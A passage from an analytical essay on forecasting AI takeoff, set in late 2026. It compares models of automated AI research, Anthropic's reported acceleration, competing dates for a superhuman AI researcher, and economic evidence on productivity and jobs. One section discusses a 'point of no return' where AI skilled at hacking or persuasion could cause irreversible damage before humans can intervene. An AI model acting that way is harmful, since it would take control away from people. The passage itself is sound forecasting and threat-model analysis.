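Davidson's estimate of the compute gap also depends partly on treating intelligence as a single quantity. In people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points. Extrapolating this to a brain ten times as large gives about 120 extra points, which Davidson thinks would be enough to get from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. On this evidence, the gap is about 10 to 100 times as much compute, far below Davidson's overall guess of 10,000. Davidson acknowledges that this comparison ignores how much AI's ability may vary between tasks. An AI with very uneven abilities could automate the 20% of tasks it does best long before those it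 does worst, which would make takeoff longer.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI based part of its model, *GATE* (2025), on Davidson's but left out the separate measure of research tasks. In *GATE*, spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do more of the economy's tasks. The extra output then pays for more chips and research. Once effective compute passes a threshold, each tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do, until AI can do all of them.

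Research enters this model as money. If *S* is the efficiency of AI software and *I* is annual spending on software research, then

growth rate of *S* = *θ* × *S*^(−*φ*) × *I*^*λ*.

Here *φ* controls how quickly discoveries get harder, *λ* controls how much extra spending helps, and *θ* is a constant. A dollar therefore buys the same amount of research whether people or cheap AIs do the work. If AI cut the cost of an hour of research a hundredfold, software in the model would improve no faster unless spending rose. *GATE* defends using total spending as a simple approach that suits both human and automated research. The model also leaves out AI research on other technologies, which would make the rest of the economy more productive.

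GATE still predicts very fast growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the economy may grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. The default settings give 23% growth in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They add three obstacles: investors are unsure how much AI can automate, AI developers capture only part of the benefits of their research, and workers can't move to new tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

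These results can't show whether broad automation would matter more to takeoff than automated AI research, because GATE largely assumes that it would. Potlogea and Ho explain that a software intelligence explosion is impossible in the model unless the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as 1,000% a year. Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, objected that its assumptions effectively ignore superhuman performance at research. GATE is more useful for studying what broad automation would do to the economy than for predicting how fast AI will improve.

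| | Davidson's model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Measure that drives automation | Effective compute | Effective compute |
| How AI research enters | AI does a growing share of research tasks | Companies spend money on research |
| Can AI labour speed up software without rapid economic growth? | Yes | No |

### The order of events by late 2026

Erdil and Barnett expected several disruptive waves of automation in ordinary work before AI caused explosive technological progress, and they expected AI itself to improve mainly because of more computing power. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicted a different order. According to that post, companies that want to win the AI race are trying to automate AI research, and work on other jobs mainly to raise or earn money. Its evidence was that almost the only competent agents in 2025 were coding agents. Owen (2024) interviewed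 AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*. They expected coding to be automated first and generating ideas to be harder to automate than engineering.

Events have followed the order that the researchers and the post described. AI writes most of Anthropic's code and has probably made the company's models improve faster, while the best models still can't do many ordinary desk jobs to a professional standard. Erdil and Barnett wrote that AI would "at every moment in time" accelerate technology mainly by automating work other than R&D. AI progress in 2026 is a counterexample. If Tadepalli is right that extra chips caused much of Anthropic's acceleration, Erdil and Barnett were closer to the truth about computing power, but AI's contribution still came through research.

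Their prediction about full automation is still open. No company has replaced all its AI researchers, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not manage a complex project over a long time, an ability that Erdil and Barnett had emphasised. The prediction would fail if a company could do without human researchers while most other desk jobs still needed people. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to reach roughly that level of research ability during 2027, so the prediction may be tested soon.

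Until then, slow progress in ordinary work is hard to interpret. AI companies have tried hard to automate their own research, so the remaining problems there are probably difficult. They have put much less effort into bookkeeping, and AI may be worse at it partly for that reason. If so, AI could catch up quickly in ordinary jobs once companies made them a priority, and a forecaster who extrapolated from its current rate of progress in those jobs would predict too slow a takeoff.

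## Turning a general capability score into a forecast of research automation

Even if a forecaster knew that the best general capability score would rise by 29 points next year, they would still need a conversion rate to forecast takeoff. That rate is how much more research labour a company gets from each extra point.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each AECI point adds to labour uplift. In September 2025, heavy users of Claude Code at the company estimated their coding speed-up at 1.25 times, according to the AI Futures Project. By October 2026, staff polls gave a figure of 12. The company's AECI score rose by about 29 points in the intervening year. If both figures describe labour uplift, it grew 9.6-fold. The 29th root of 9.6 is about 1.08, so each point added about 8%. The next table keeps the starting point and varies the uplift in October 2026.

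| Uplift in October 2026 | Gain in labour per point | Growth in labour over the next 29 points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (staff polls) | 8.1% | 9.6-fold |
| 10 (Cotra's estimate) | 7.4% | 8-fold |
| 4 | 4.1% | 3.2-fold |
| 2 | 1.6% | 1.6-fold |

Two forecasters who agree exactly about next year's scores could therefore differ sixfold about the growth in research labour.

The last column assumes a constant conversion rate, but the rate probably rises as AI takes over more of the work. Under Amdahl's law, if AI does its share almost instantly, going from 10% to 20% automation raises the uplift from 1.11 to 1.25, while going from 80% to 90% raises it from 5 to 10. A steady rise in the score can therefore produce an ever faster rise in labour, until only tasks that AI can't learn are left.

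### Davidson's reading of the METR report

Davidson used METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI, to re-estimate each step of the feedback loop.

Scores rose by about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, and this produced far more extra labour than Davidson would have expected from such a modest rise.

Davidson only slightly changed the estimate for the next step, from labour to total research effort. The doubling is evidence against only the strictest bottleneck views. It is too small to test the milder view that a shortage of chips will cap progress at several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible. The best new algorithms may also work only in ever larger training runs. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

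The last step, from research effort to a higher score, looks a little stronger than before. METR thinks causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so each unit of effort may have produced more progress than people assumed.

These estimates depend on one another. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration still has to explain it. Either research became more productive for some other reason, which strengthens the last step, or Anthropic greatly increased its hiring or its supply of chips for experiments. A sceptic can't simply go back to the old forecast unless there was no real acceleration.

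Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is much closer than it seemed, but finds only moderate new evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. A better conversion rate brings the date of automation forward. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how well labour can replace chips and how fast discoveries get harder, and the report offers little new evidence on either.

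### Five dates from similar evidence

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several measures to calculate when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive. Nearly all the evidence came from one company, Anthropic, so the results show how much a forecast depends on the measure.

| What the method extrapolates | Forecast date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste, at the recent rate of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
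| Labour uplift, as reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The full AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

For the last method, they kept only the simulations in which AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate by November 2026, which is how they interpreted METR's results.

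The filtered model gives the earliest date for two reasons. It includes the feedback loop, so progress keeps accelerating, whereas the research taste method extends the recent rate in a straight line. It also starts from a more capable AI. In the median simulation that passes the filter, AI already had the research taste of a typical company researcher by September 2026.

That starting point may be wrong. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but only on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents they tested on less structured projects showed poor judgement. If AI's taste is still below that of a typical researcher, the February date is too early.

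Labour uplift gives the latest date, even though it starts from the staff polls, which probably overstate uplift. The method assumes that uplift grows by a constant percentage each month, so it misses the extra growth as the last human tasks disappear. These two errors push the date in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

The method that uses the uplift per ECI point gives two dates, one for each assumption about how much AI helped a year ago. If the staff's reports are accurate, AI already helped somewhat then and the conversion rate has risen steadily since, which gives December 2027. If AI did nothing useful a year ago, the whole rise happened in 12 months, and extrapolating that steeper rise gives July 2027.

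Past data affect the filtered model in the same way. Its forecast moves later when the filter also requires AI to have sped up progress 1.2 times in May 2026. If AI added 20% to the pace in May and 70% in November, its contribution doubled about every 3.3 months. If it had added only 10% in May, the doubling time would be 2.1 months. A forecaster therefore needs good estimates for both dates, but METR concentrated on October.

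Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives SAR somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz adds that small changes in an accelerating trend can move its end point a long way, and the table shows this.

### Why the August forecast missed the acceleration

Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the same group, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. The group hasn't firmly concluded what went wrong, but its published inputs show how far off the forecast was.

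In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, and that the speedup above the normal pace of 1 doubled every five months. The coding uplift in November would then be about 2.5. If all research had sped up as much as coding, labour and chips mattered equally to research, and training compute had supplied half of earlier progress, algorithms would improve about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast, which would require a labour uplift of about 5.8.

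METR's range for the overall acceleration is 1.3 to 3, and Kokotajlo's August inputs imply a value close to the bottom of that range. When a measurement this uncertain conflicts with a forecast, part of the error may be in the measurement. A forecaster who gave weight to both would expect an AI-driven pace below 1.7, but the filtered simulations assume 1.7.

The change of measure also affected how the group judged its older scenario, AI 2027. In August it found that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed, with research uplift further behind than most other measures. In November it calculated from METR's report that AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change reflects new evidence, but the August figure averaged many measures, while the November figure used only one.

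### A much lower estimate from OpenAI

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that these forecasts use too high a conversion rate. Tadepalli had earlier explained Anthropic's acceleration with a labour uplift of 7, but then calculated that a company with such an uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its chips for experiments, than give up AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

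OpenAI has asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of the compute cuts progress to 85% of its former level (0.7^0.45), and labour would have to work 1.34 times as fast to make up for the loss. The answer about staff gives nearly the same figure. Tadepalli settles on about 1.3, which would make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast.

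Questions about trade-offs are harder to answer carelessly than questions about how many times faster someone works. But the survey used GPT-5.2 as its baseline, which was already useful, so it measures only the uplift gained since that model. Tadepalli thinks the true uplift is higher than 1.3, though far below 7. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI and GPT-6 Astra scored 169. If the latest models were about 15 points ahead of GPT-5.2, an uplift of 1.3 would be a gain of 1.8% per point, less than a quarter of the rate from Anthropic's polls.

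More chips for experiments could fill part of the gap. Tadepalli calculates that having twice as many as the trend predicts would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason for doubt. Its latest Gemini models caught up with competitors that seemed to have much better internal models, which would be surprising if internal models determined who progressed fastest. That evidence is weaker, because outsiders can compare only released models.

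### Time horizon as the middle step

Some forecasters use METR's time horizon to turn scores into forecasts of research automation. They estimate the horizon from the ECI and then decide how long a horizon an automated coder would need, and both steps have caused problems.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a 20-month delay if horizons double every four months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the estimates between June and October, so the delay may be longer.

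The required horizon is even less certain. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) still considered the time horizon trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI would automate coding. In the same post, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

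By August, the AI Futures Project had written that time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasts, and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder. It gave most weight to coding uplift instead. Kokotajlo estimated that an automated coder would make coding about 20 times as fast. To go from a speedup of 2 to 20, the excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months and gives a date around May 2028.

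A third method used revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI. All three gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same people had chosen the inputs for all three.

### Kwa's simpler model

METR's Thomas Kwa criticized time horizon in February because he suspected it was too loosely defined for anyone to settle whether each doubling is easier than the last. He wanted to forecast from more direct measures, such as uplift, and built a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

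Kwa's model converts effective compute directly into *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

*f* = σ(*v* × (ln *E* − ln *E*₅₀)).

Here σ is the S-shaped logistic curve from the ECI formula, *E* is effective compute, and *E*₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks. Kwa calls *v* automation velocity. It determines how quickly automation rises with effective compute, which must grow by a factor of e^(1/*v*) to raise automation from 50% to 73%. Kwa guessed that 1/*v* lies between 1.5 and 4.2. He also assumed that in early 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year.

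The next table shows how long automation would take to go from 50% to 99% if that growth stayed constant.

| 1/*v* | Growth in effective compute for 50% to 73% | Growth for 50% to 99% | Time for 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5-fold | 1,000-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2.85 | 17-fold | 500,000-fold | 5.1 years |
| 4.2 | 67-fold | 240 million-fold | 7.5 years |

The conversion rate alone changes the forecast by almost five years. In Kwa's simulations, where automation also speeds up research and compute growth eventually slows, the median date for 99% automation is 2032. This is five years later than the AI Futures Project's date for SAR, partly because Kwa deliberately made cautious assumptions. In this model, AI never automates all of the work or develops superhuman research taste, and each remaining human task is a strict bottleneck.

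Events in 2026 provide a first test. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January. Extending the ranges at a constant rate to October gives a labour uplift of roughly 1.5 to 5. Cotra's estimate of about 10 for Anthropic is well above that range. Tadepalli's figure of 1.3, derived from OpenAI's survey, is just below it but leaves out any uplift from GPT-5.2 itself. If Cotra is right, either the conversion is faster than Kwa thought or AI was already doing more research tasks in January than Kwa assumed.

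Kwa expected any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers (SAR) before 2036, unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. His own model can't forecast what happens after SAR, because it treats coding and research taste as one skill and leaves out superhuman research taste, which drives the AI Futures Model's forecasts from that point.

### Capability and efficiency

Adding up research labour treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli's October 2026 paper, therefore replaces this total with two quantities, capability and efficiency. It defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much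 research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power.

A software intelligence explosion requires both the range of tasks AI can do and the efficiency with which it runs to grow fast enough. Suppose efficiency rises sharply but AI can still do only 80% of the tasks. A company could then run millions of AI researchers, but research would still have to wait for people to finish the other 20%. If AI instead learns every task but runs no more efficiently, a company whose chips can run 1,000 AI researchers would still have 1,000, spread over more tasks, and its progress would slow as discoveries got harder.

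The paper expresses each requirement as a ratio that must exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research labour

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − *σ*) × growth rate of research labour).

In the second ratio, *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in *GATE*.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold, while research labour grew at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient (2^1.07).

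Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, and after cumulative research has doubled, the same chips can run 2,100. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so 2,000 researchers would finish it in the same time as the last one. The extra 100 make it about 5% quicker. At that rate, the time per doubling would halve only after about 14 doublings. The next table compares this with the ends of Tadepalli's 95% interval, assuming AI can do all the tasks.

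| Efficiency returns | Researchers after one doubling of research | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1,370 | 46% longer |
| 1.07 | 2,100 | 5% shorter |
| 2.52 | 5,740 | 65% shorter |

The capability returns are much higher, at 3.45, but they rest on more assumptions. Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the share from time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and that research tasks vary in length in the same way as the longer tasks in METR's suite. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI couldn't do before. If AI could do half the work, the next two doublings would raise its share to 80% and then 92%.

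Compute stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion, so Tadepalli counts only the 46% of growth in time horizon that he attributes to better software. On these figures, doubling cumulative research shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do by a factor of 2.5. The limit that those tasks place on total research rises 11-fold, though a twofold rise would be enough.

The margin looks safe, but it depends on time horizon, which is a flawed measure. AI fails some short tasks that need judgement and completes some very long ones that are easy to check, so length is a poor guide to which tasks remain to be automated. Naam's finding that horizons grow more slowly in real work could also narrow the margin, but the capability returns would fall to 1 only if the true doubling time were about 15 months, rather than the 131 days the paper uses.

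Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of them and capability returns in 85%, but both exceeded 1 in only 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, since it depends on the chosen ranges. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust result.

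The rate of efficiency progress also accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. Tadepalli pooled four widely differing estimates of this rate. The most relevant one tracks the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions and, used alone, would give efficiency returns of about 1.4. An estimate that counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of training would give about 0.1.

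### Measuring efficiency

Neither a general score nor a test of research ability measures efficiency in this sense. The ECI measures how well a model performs, regardless of how much computing power it uses. If a new model matched an old one's score with a tenth of the computing power, the ECI would not change, but a company could run ten times as many AI researchers. Research tests usually give an agent a budget and grade what it produces, so they also miss most of the change. A forecaster could track both kinds of measure and still not know whether the efficiency returns were 0.5 or 2.

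Companies could measure efficiency by fixing a set of research tasks and a standard of work, then recording every few months the least computing power any model needed to meet that standard. Labour uplift partly reflects efficiency, because models that need less computing power let each researcher run more agents, but it also reflects gains in capability.

Tadepalli's model has large gaps too. It leaves out the chips that run experiments, and when Ho and Whitfill counted those, their estimates of returns to research fell well below 1. It also treats superhuman research taste only as a gain in efficiency. If AI could choose experiments far better than any person, as the AI Futures Project expects, progress could accelerate even if the efficiency returns estimated from Tadepalli's historical data are below 1.

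### Ord and the time each generation takes

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions the equations that most of these models share. These equations usually make the speed of improvement proportional to some power of AI's current level. If the power is above 1, growth accelerates and the level becomes infinite at a finite date. Tadepalli's two conditions, for example, imply both results.

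Ord shows that growth can eventually outpace every exponential without ever becoming infinite at a finite date. This happens if the speed of improvement is proportional to *A* × log *A*, where *A* is AI's level. For growth to become infinite at a finite date, the generation time, which is the time for one trip round the feedback loop, must shrink rapidly towards zero.

Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to build the next, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. Capability rises about 1,000-fold in a year, and even faster the year after, but it stays finite at every date. It could approach infinity by a fixed date only if the three-month cycle kept shrinking. Training runs, experiments and safety checks all take time, so Ord expects very fast growth to end when developers can't shorten the cycle any further.

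Ord also points out that models of efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. They may therefore give a lower limit on what could happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that brought greater gains than making it cheaper. Forecasting growth in intelligence would require knowing how much a more intelligent AI improves its successor and how long the successor takes to build. The ECI measures neither, though outsiders could make a first estimate of the build time from the dates on which companies begin to use each new model internally.

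## What uneven progress implies for economic and social forecasts

An AI company could release a better model every month while hospitals, schools and building sites changed little. Whether that counts as a fast takeoff depends on whether the forecaster measures AI itself or its effects on the world.

### Economic output as a yardstick

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed judging takeoff by the growth of the world economy. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, he would call takeoff slow if the world economy doubled over some four-year period and only afterwards doubled within a single year for the first time.

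Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, while the world economy normally grows by about 3%. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be faster than any economic change in history, but people would have several years to notice it. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because developers can usually build a weaker version of a technology first, and a weaker version of extremely powerful AI would already be worth a great deal.

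AI Impacts checked whether the world economy had ever doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, a time for which output estimates are sparse. A fast takeoff by Christiano's definition would therefore have almost no precedent.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on that check, objects that output may rise too late to be a useful signal. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe. AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. An AI that was very good at hacking or persuasion could do irreversible damage before most firms had found a use for it. Kokotajlo also cites European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world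 output didn't grow much faster until the 19th century. He admits that the analogy is loose and that growth could also accelerate before the point of no return.

Christiano replied that companies can develop and sell AI products much faster than they could earlier technologies, so each generation of AI could affect the economy before a much better one exists. His argument is stronger for software that people can start using the same day than for robots or hospital equipment.

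The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises another problem. AI could improve steadily for years but remain too small a part of the economy to affect total output until shortly before it overtakes people. In a reply, Christiano considers the simplest case, where AI output adds to human output. The next table extends his calculation to other growth rates, holding human output constant.

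| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output in the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200% of human output | 2.9-fold |
| 3-fold | 100% | 2-fold |
| 4-fold | 50% | 1.5-fold |
| 10-fold | 13% | 1.1-fold |

Christiano defines takeoff as fast if AI output grows more than about threefold a year, and slow otherwise. He thought AI output was already growing faster than that, and raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, mostly in cases close to the boundary. He also expected growth to slow because people and AI make each other more productive and because chips take time to build.

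The result also depends on how much AI research is worth. Christiano thinks takeoff will probably look fast under some reasonable valuations of AI research and slow under others. Forecasters who measure takeoff by output therefore still have to choose between research ability and general ability.

### Weak links

A weak link is a task that stays slow and so limits the output of the whole process. The economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti use this idea to argue that even very capable AI will raise growth gradually. In their model, tasks complement one another, so an unlimited supply of software can't make up for a shortage of electricians.

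Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks at no cost and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of spending, output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Setting *s* to one half in the same formula gives the limit on research with unlimited AI labour and fixed chips, which was discussed earlier.

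| What AI does at no cost | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 1.01 times the output | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (33%) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value, which implies that perfectly automating every desk job would raise output by only about a fifth. With a value of 0.75, output would more than triple.

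Jones and Tonetti's full model adds a feedback loop in which automation helps people find new ideas, and those ideas make more automation possible. In the January 2026 version, they estimated that this acceleration would make output 4% higher by 2040 than under steady growth, and 19% higher by 2060. They revised those figures to 3% and 13% in March.

The slow acceleration comes from extrapolating past trends. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT what share of tasks machines had taken over, and its answers implied 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Combined with data on output and income, these figures suggest that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Jones and Tonetti also assume that the list of tasks never changes and that people become 0.5% more productive each year.

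ChatGPT's estimate is the least reliable of these inputs. If automation had proceeded half as fast as estimated, the minimum advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The model could still be right about weak links, but its forecast dates would have little basis.

Jones and Tonetti also ran the model with machines in every industry improving as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, when income per person is about 2.4 times the old trend, compared with 1.03 times with slower progress. In the model, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people have to keep doing some essential tasks. In updated slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) puts growth in this case at 13% by 2040.

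It also matters which tasks AI gets better at. According to Jones and Tonetti, if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over another task, 87% of the growth in US business productivity since then would not have happened. If an AI is already excellent at programming, becoming far better at it would therefore add little to output. Learning to rewire a house would add much more, even if the AI's average benchmark score hardly moved.

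Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this model but predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by around 2030. Slow human work would then no longer hold growth back, and the remaining weak links would be inputs such as energy. Jones and Tonetti's historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. But the post's forecast assumes that AI's rapid progress at desk work will carry over to physical work, where there is much less evidence.

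*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive, so even a perfect forecast of the ECI would leave most of their disagreement unresolved. They expected US growth of only about 4% a year even if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks.

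### The US economy in late 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that US business output outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, with no increase in hours worked. Output per hour therefore rose at the same rate, the strongest increase in six years, as Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) reports.

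Quarterly productivity figures are noisy, and the change over a full year is much smaller. The bureau first estimated the yearly increase at 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and raised its estimate to 2.4% in December.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
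| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but at about its average rate since the Second World War. Over roughly the same year, the best models went from failing nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving nearly all of them, and METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled. An economist would have no reason to suspect either change from the productivity figures alone.

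Workers' share of income has changed more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 52.7% of nonfarm business output, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that, on a broader measure of national income, 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

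AI could have contributed to this. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) expect AI to increase demand for machines faster than firms can supply them. The machines' owners would then receive more of the gains for several years. But the record low is not good evidence of AI-driven automation, because labour's share had been falling since long before generative AI and profits can rise for many other reasons.

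### Why output has lagged behind ability

A large increase in AI's abilities can have a small effect on output because the effect is the product of several fractions. Suppose that office work accounts for a third of the economy, AI can do 20% of it, firms use AI for a quarter of that, and each use halves the cost. The saving is 1/3 × 20% × 25% × 50%, or about 0.8% of output. If AI becomes able to do 40% of office work and nothing else changes, the saving rises to 1.7%. If AI can still do only 20% but firms use it for all of that work, the saving rises to 3.3%.

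Missing abilities explain much of the gap in office and physical work. None of the models Epoch AI tested on its own office tasks produced work that met Epoch's standard, so many firms that seem slow to adopt AI may have nothing good enough to adopt. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year, and language models can do few of the main tasks in that sector.

Slow adoption matters more where AI already works well. Programming is the clearest case. Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, while many other firms with access to similar models still write most of theirs by hand. Jones notes that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before electric motors paid off, and output can fall at first while firms pay for such changes.

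**Regulation** can keep people in a job after AI has learned to do it. In most places, a model can draft a prescription but a licensed person has to sign it. Both regulation and technical limits have delayed self-driving cars. Jones points out that they first completed a desert race for the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, more than 20 years ago. For much of the time since, they were not good enough, regardless of the law. Researchers can separate the two causes by comparing cities with different rules for the same vehicle.

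Economic statistics miss some of AI's benefits. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that AI's largest benefit may be extra years of healthy life, which economic output mostly leaves out. Output also excludes unpaid work at home. Automated research is especially hard to measure because national accounts value most research at what it costs. If AI did the same research for a tenth of the price, the accounts could record less research. Output can also overstate AI's benefits, because building data centres adds to it even if the AI inside them turns out to be useless.

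Forecasters need to know which of these causes is at work because they disappear at different speeds. A new model can supply a missing ability as soon as it is released, and firms that already use AI would benefit within weeks. Adoption and regulation change over years. If missing abilities explain most of the gap in office work, statistics that show little change in 2026 are a poor guide to 2028.

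They are an even poorer guide to how fast AI is improving. In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a discussion of the economist Eli Dourado's doubts about AI's economic impact, one reader points out that such doubts are compatible with a gradual takeoff that has little effect on the economy.

### Jobs

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they do. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones explains this with weak links. Radiologists do more than read scans, and reading them faster leaves more time for their other work. Automating three quarters of a job can therefore raise wages, but automating all of it lowers them, which Jones expects to happen to Uber drivers.

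An employment forecast depends on the last tasks AI learns to do in each occupation, and neither research ability nor an average score is a good measure of progress on those tasks. If a model went from doing 60% of an accountant's tasks to doing 90%, accountants' incomes could rise, but accountants could then lose their jobs once the model learned the remaining 10%.

So far, evidence that AI has caused job losses is weak. In the best-known study, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. But *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026), a management paper, cites work by Frank and co-authors showing that the decline began in 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Nearly half of the decline had happened by June 2023, too soon for firms to have automated hundreds of thousands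 of jobs. Frank and co-authors blame higher interest rates and cuts at technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic.

Their timing argument is convincing for the first half of the decline but doesn't explain the second half, when AI was better and more firms used it. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* that trials and surveys now cover customer support, software, law and writing. But faster work on one task can lead a firm either to cut staff or to take on more customers.

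Korinek and colleagues also find that AI's effects on the labour market have been muted. They say this could mean either that the effects will stay small or that large ones have only just begun. Their scenarios show how different the next four years could be.

| By 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |

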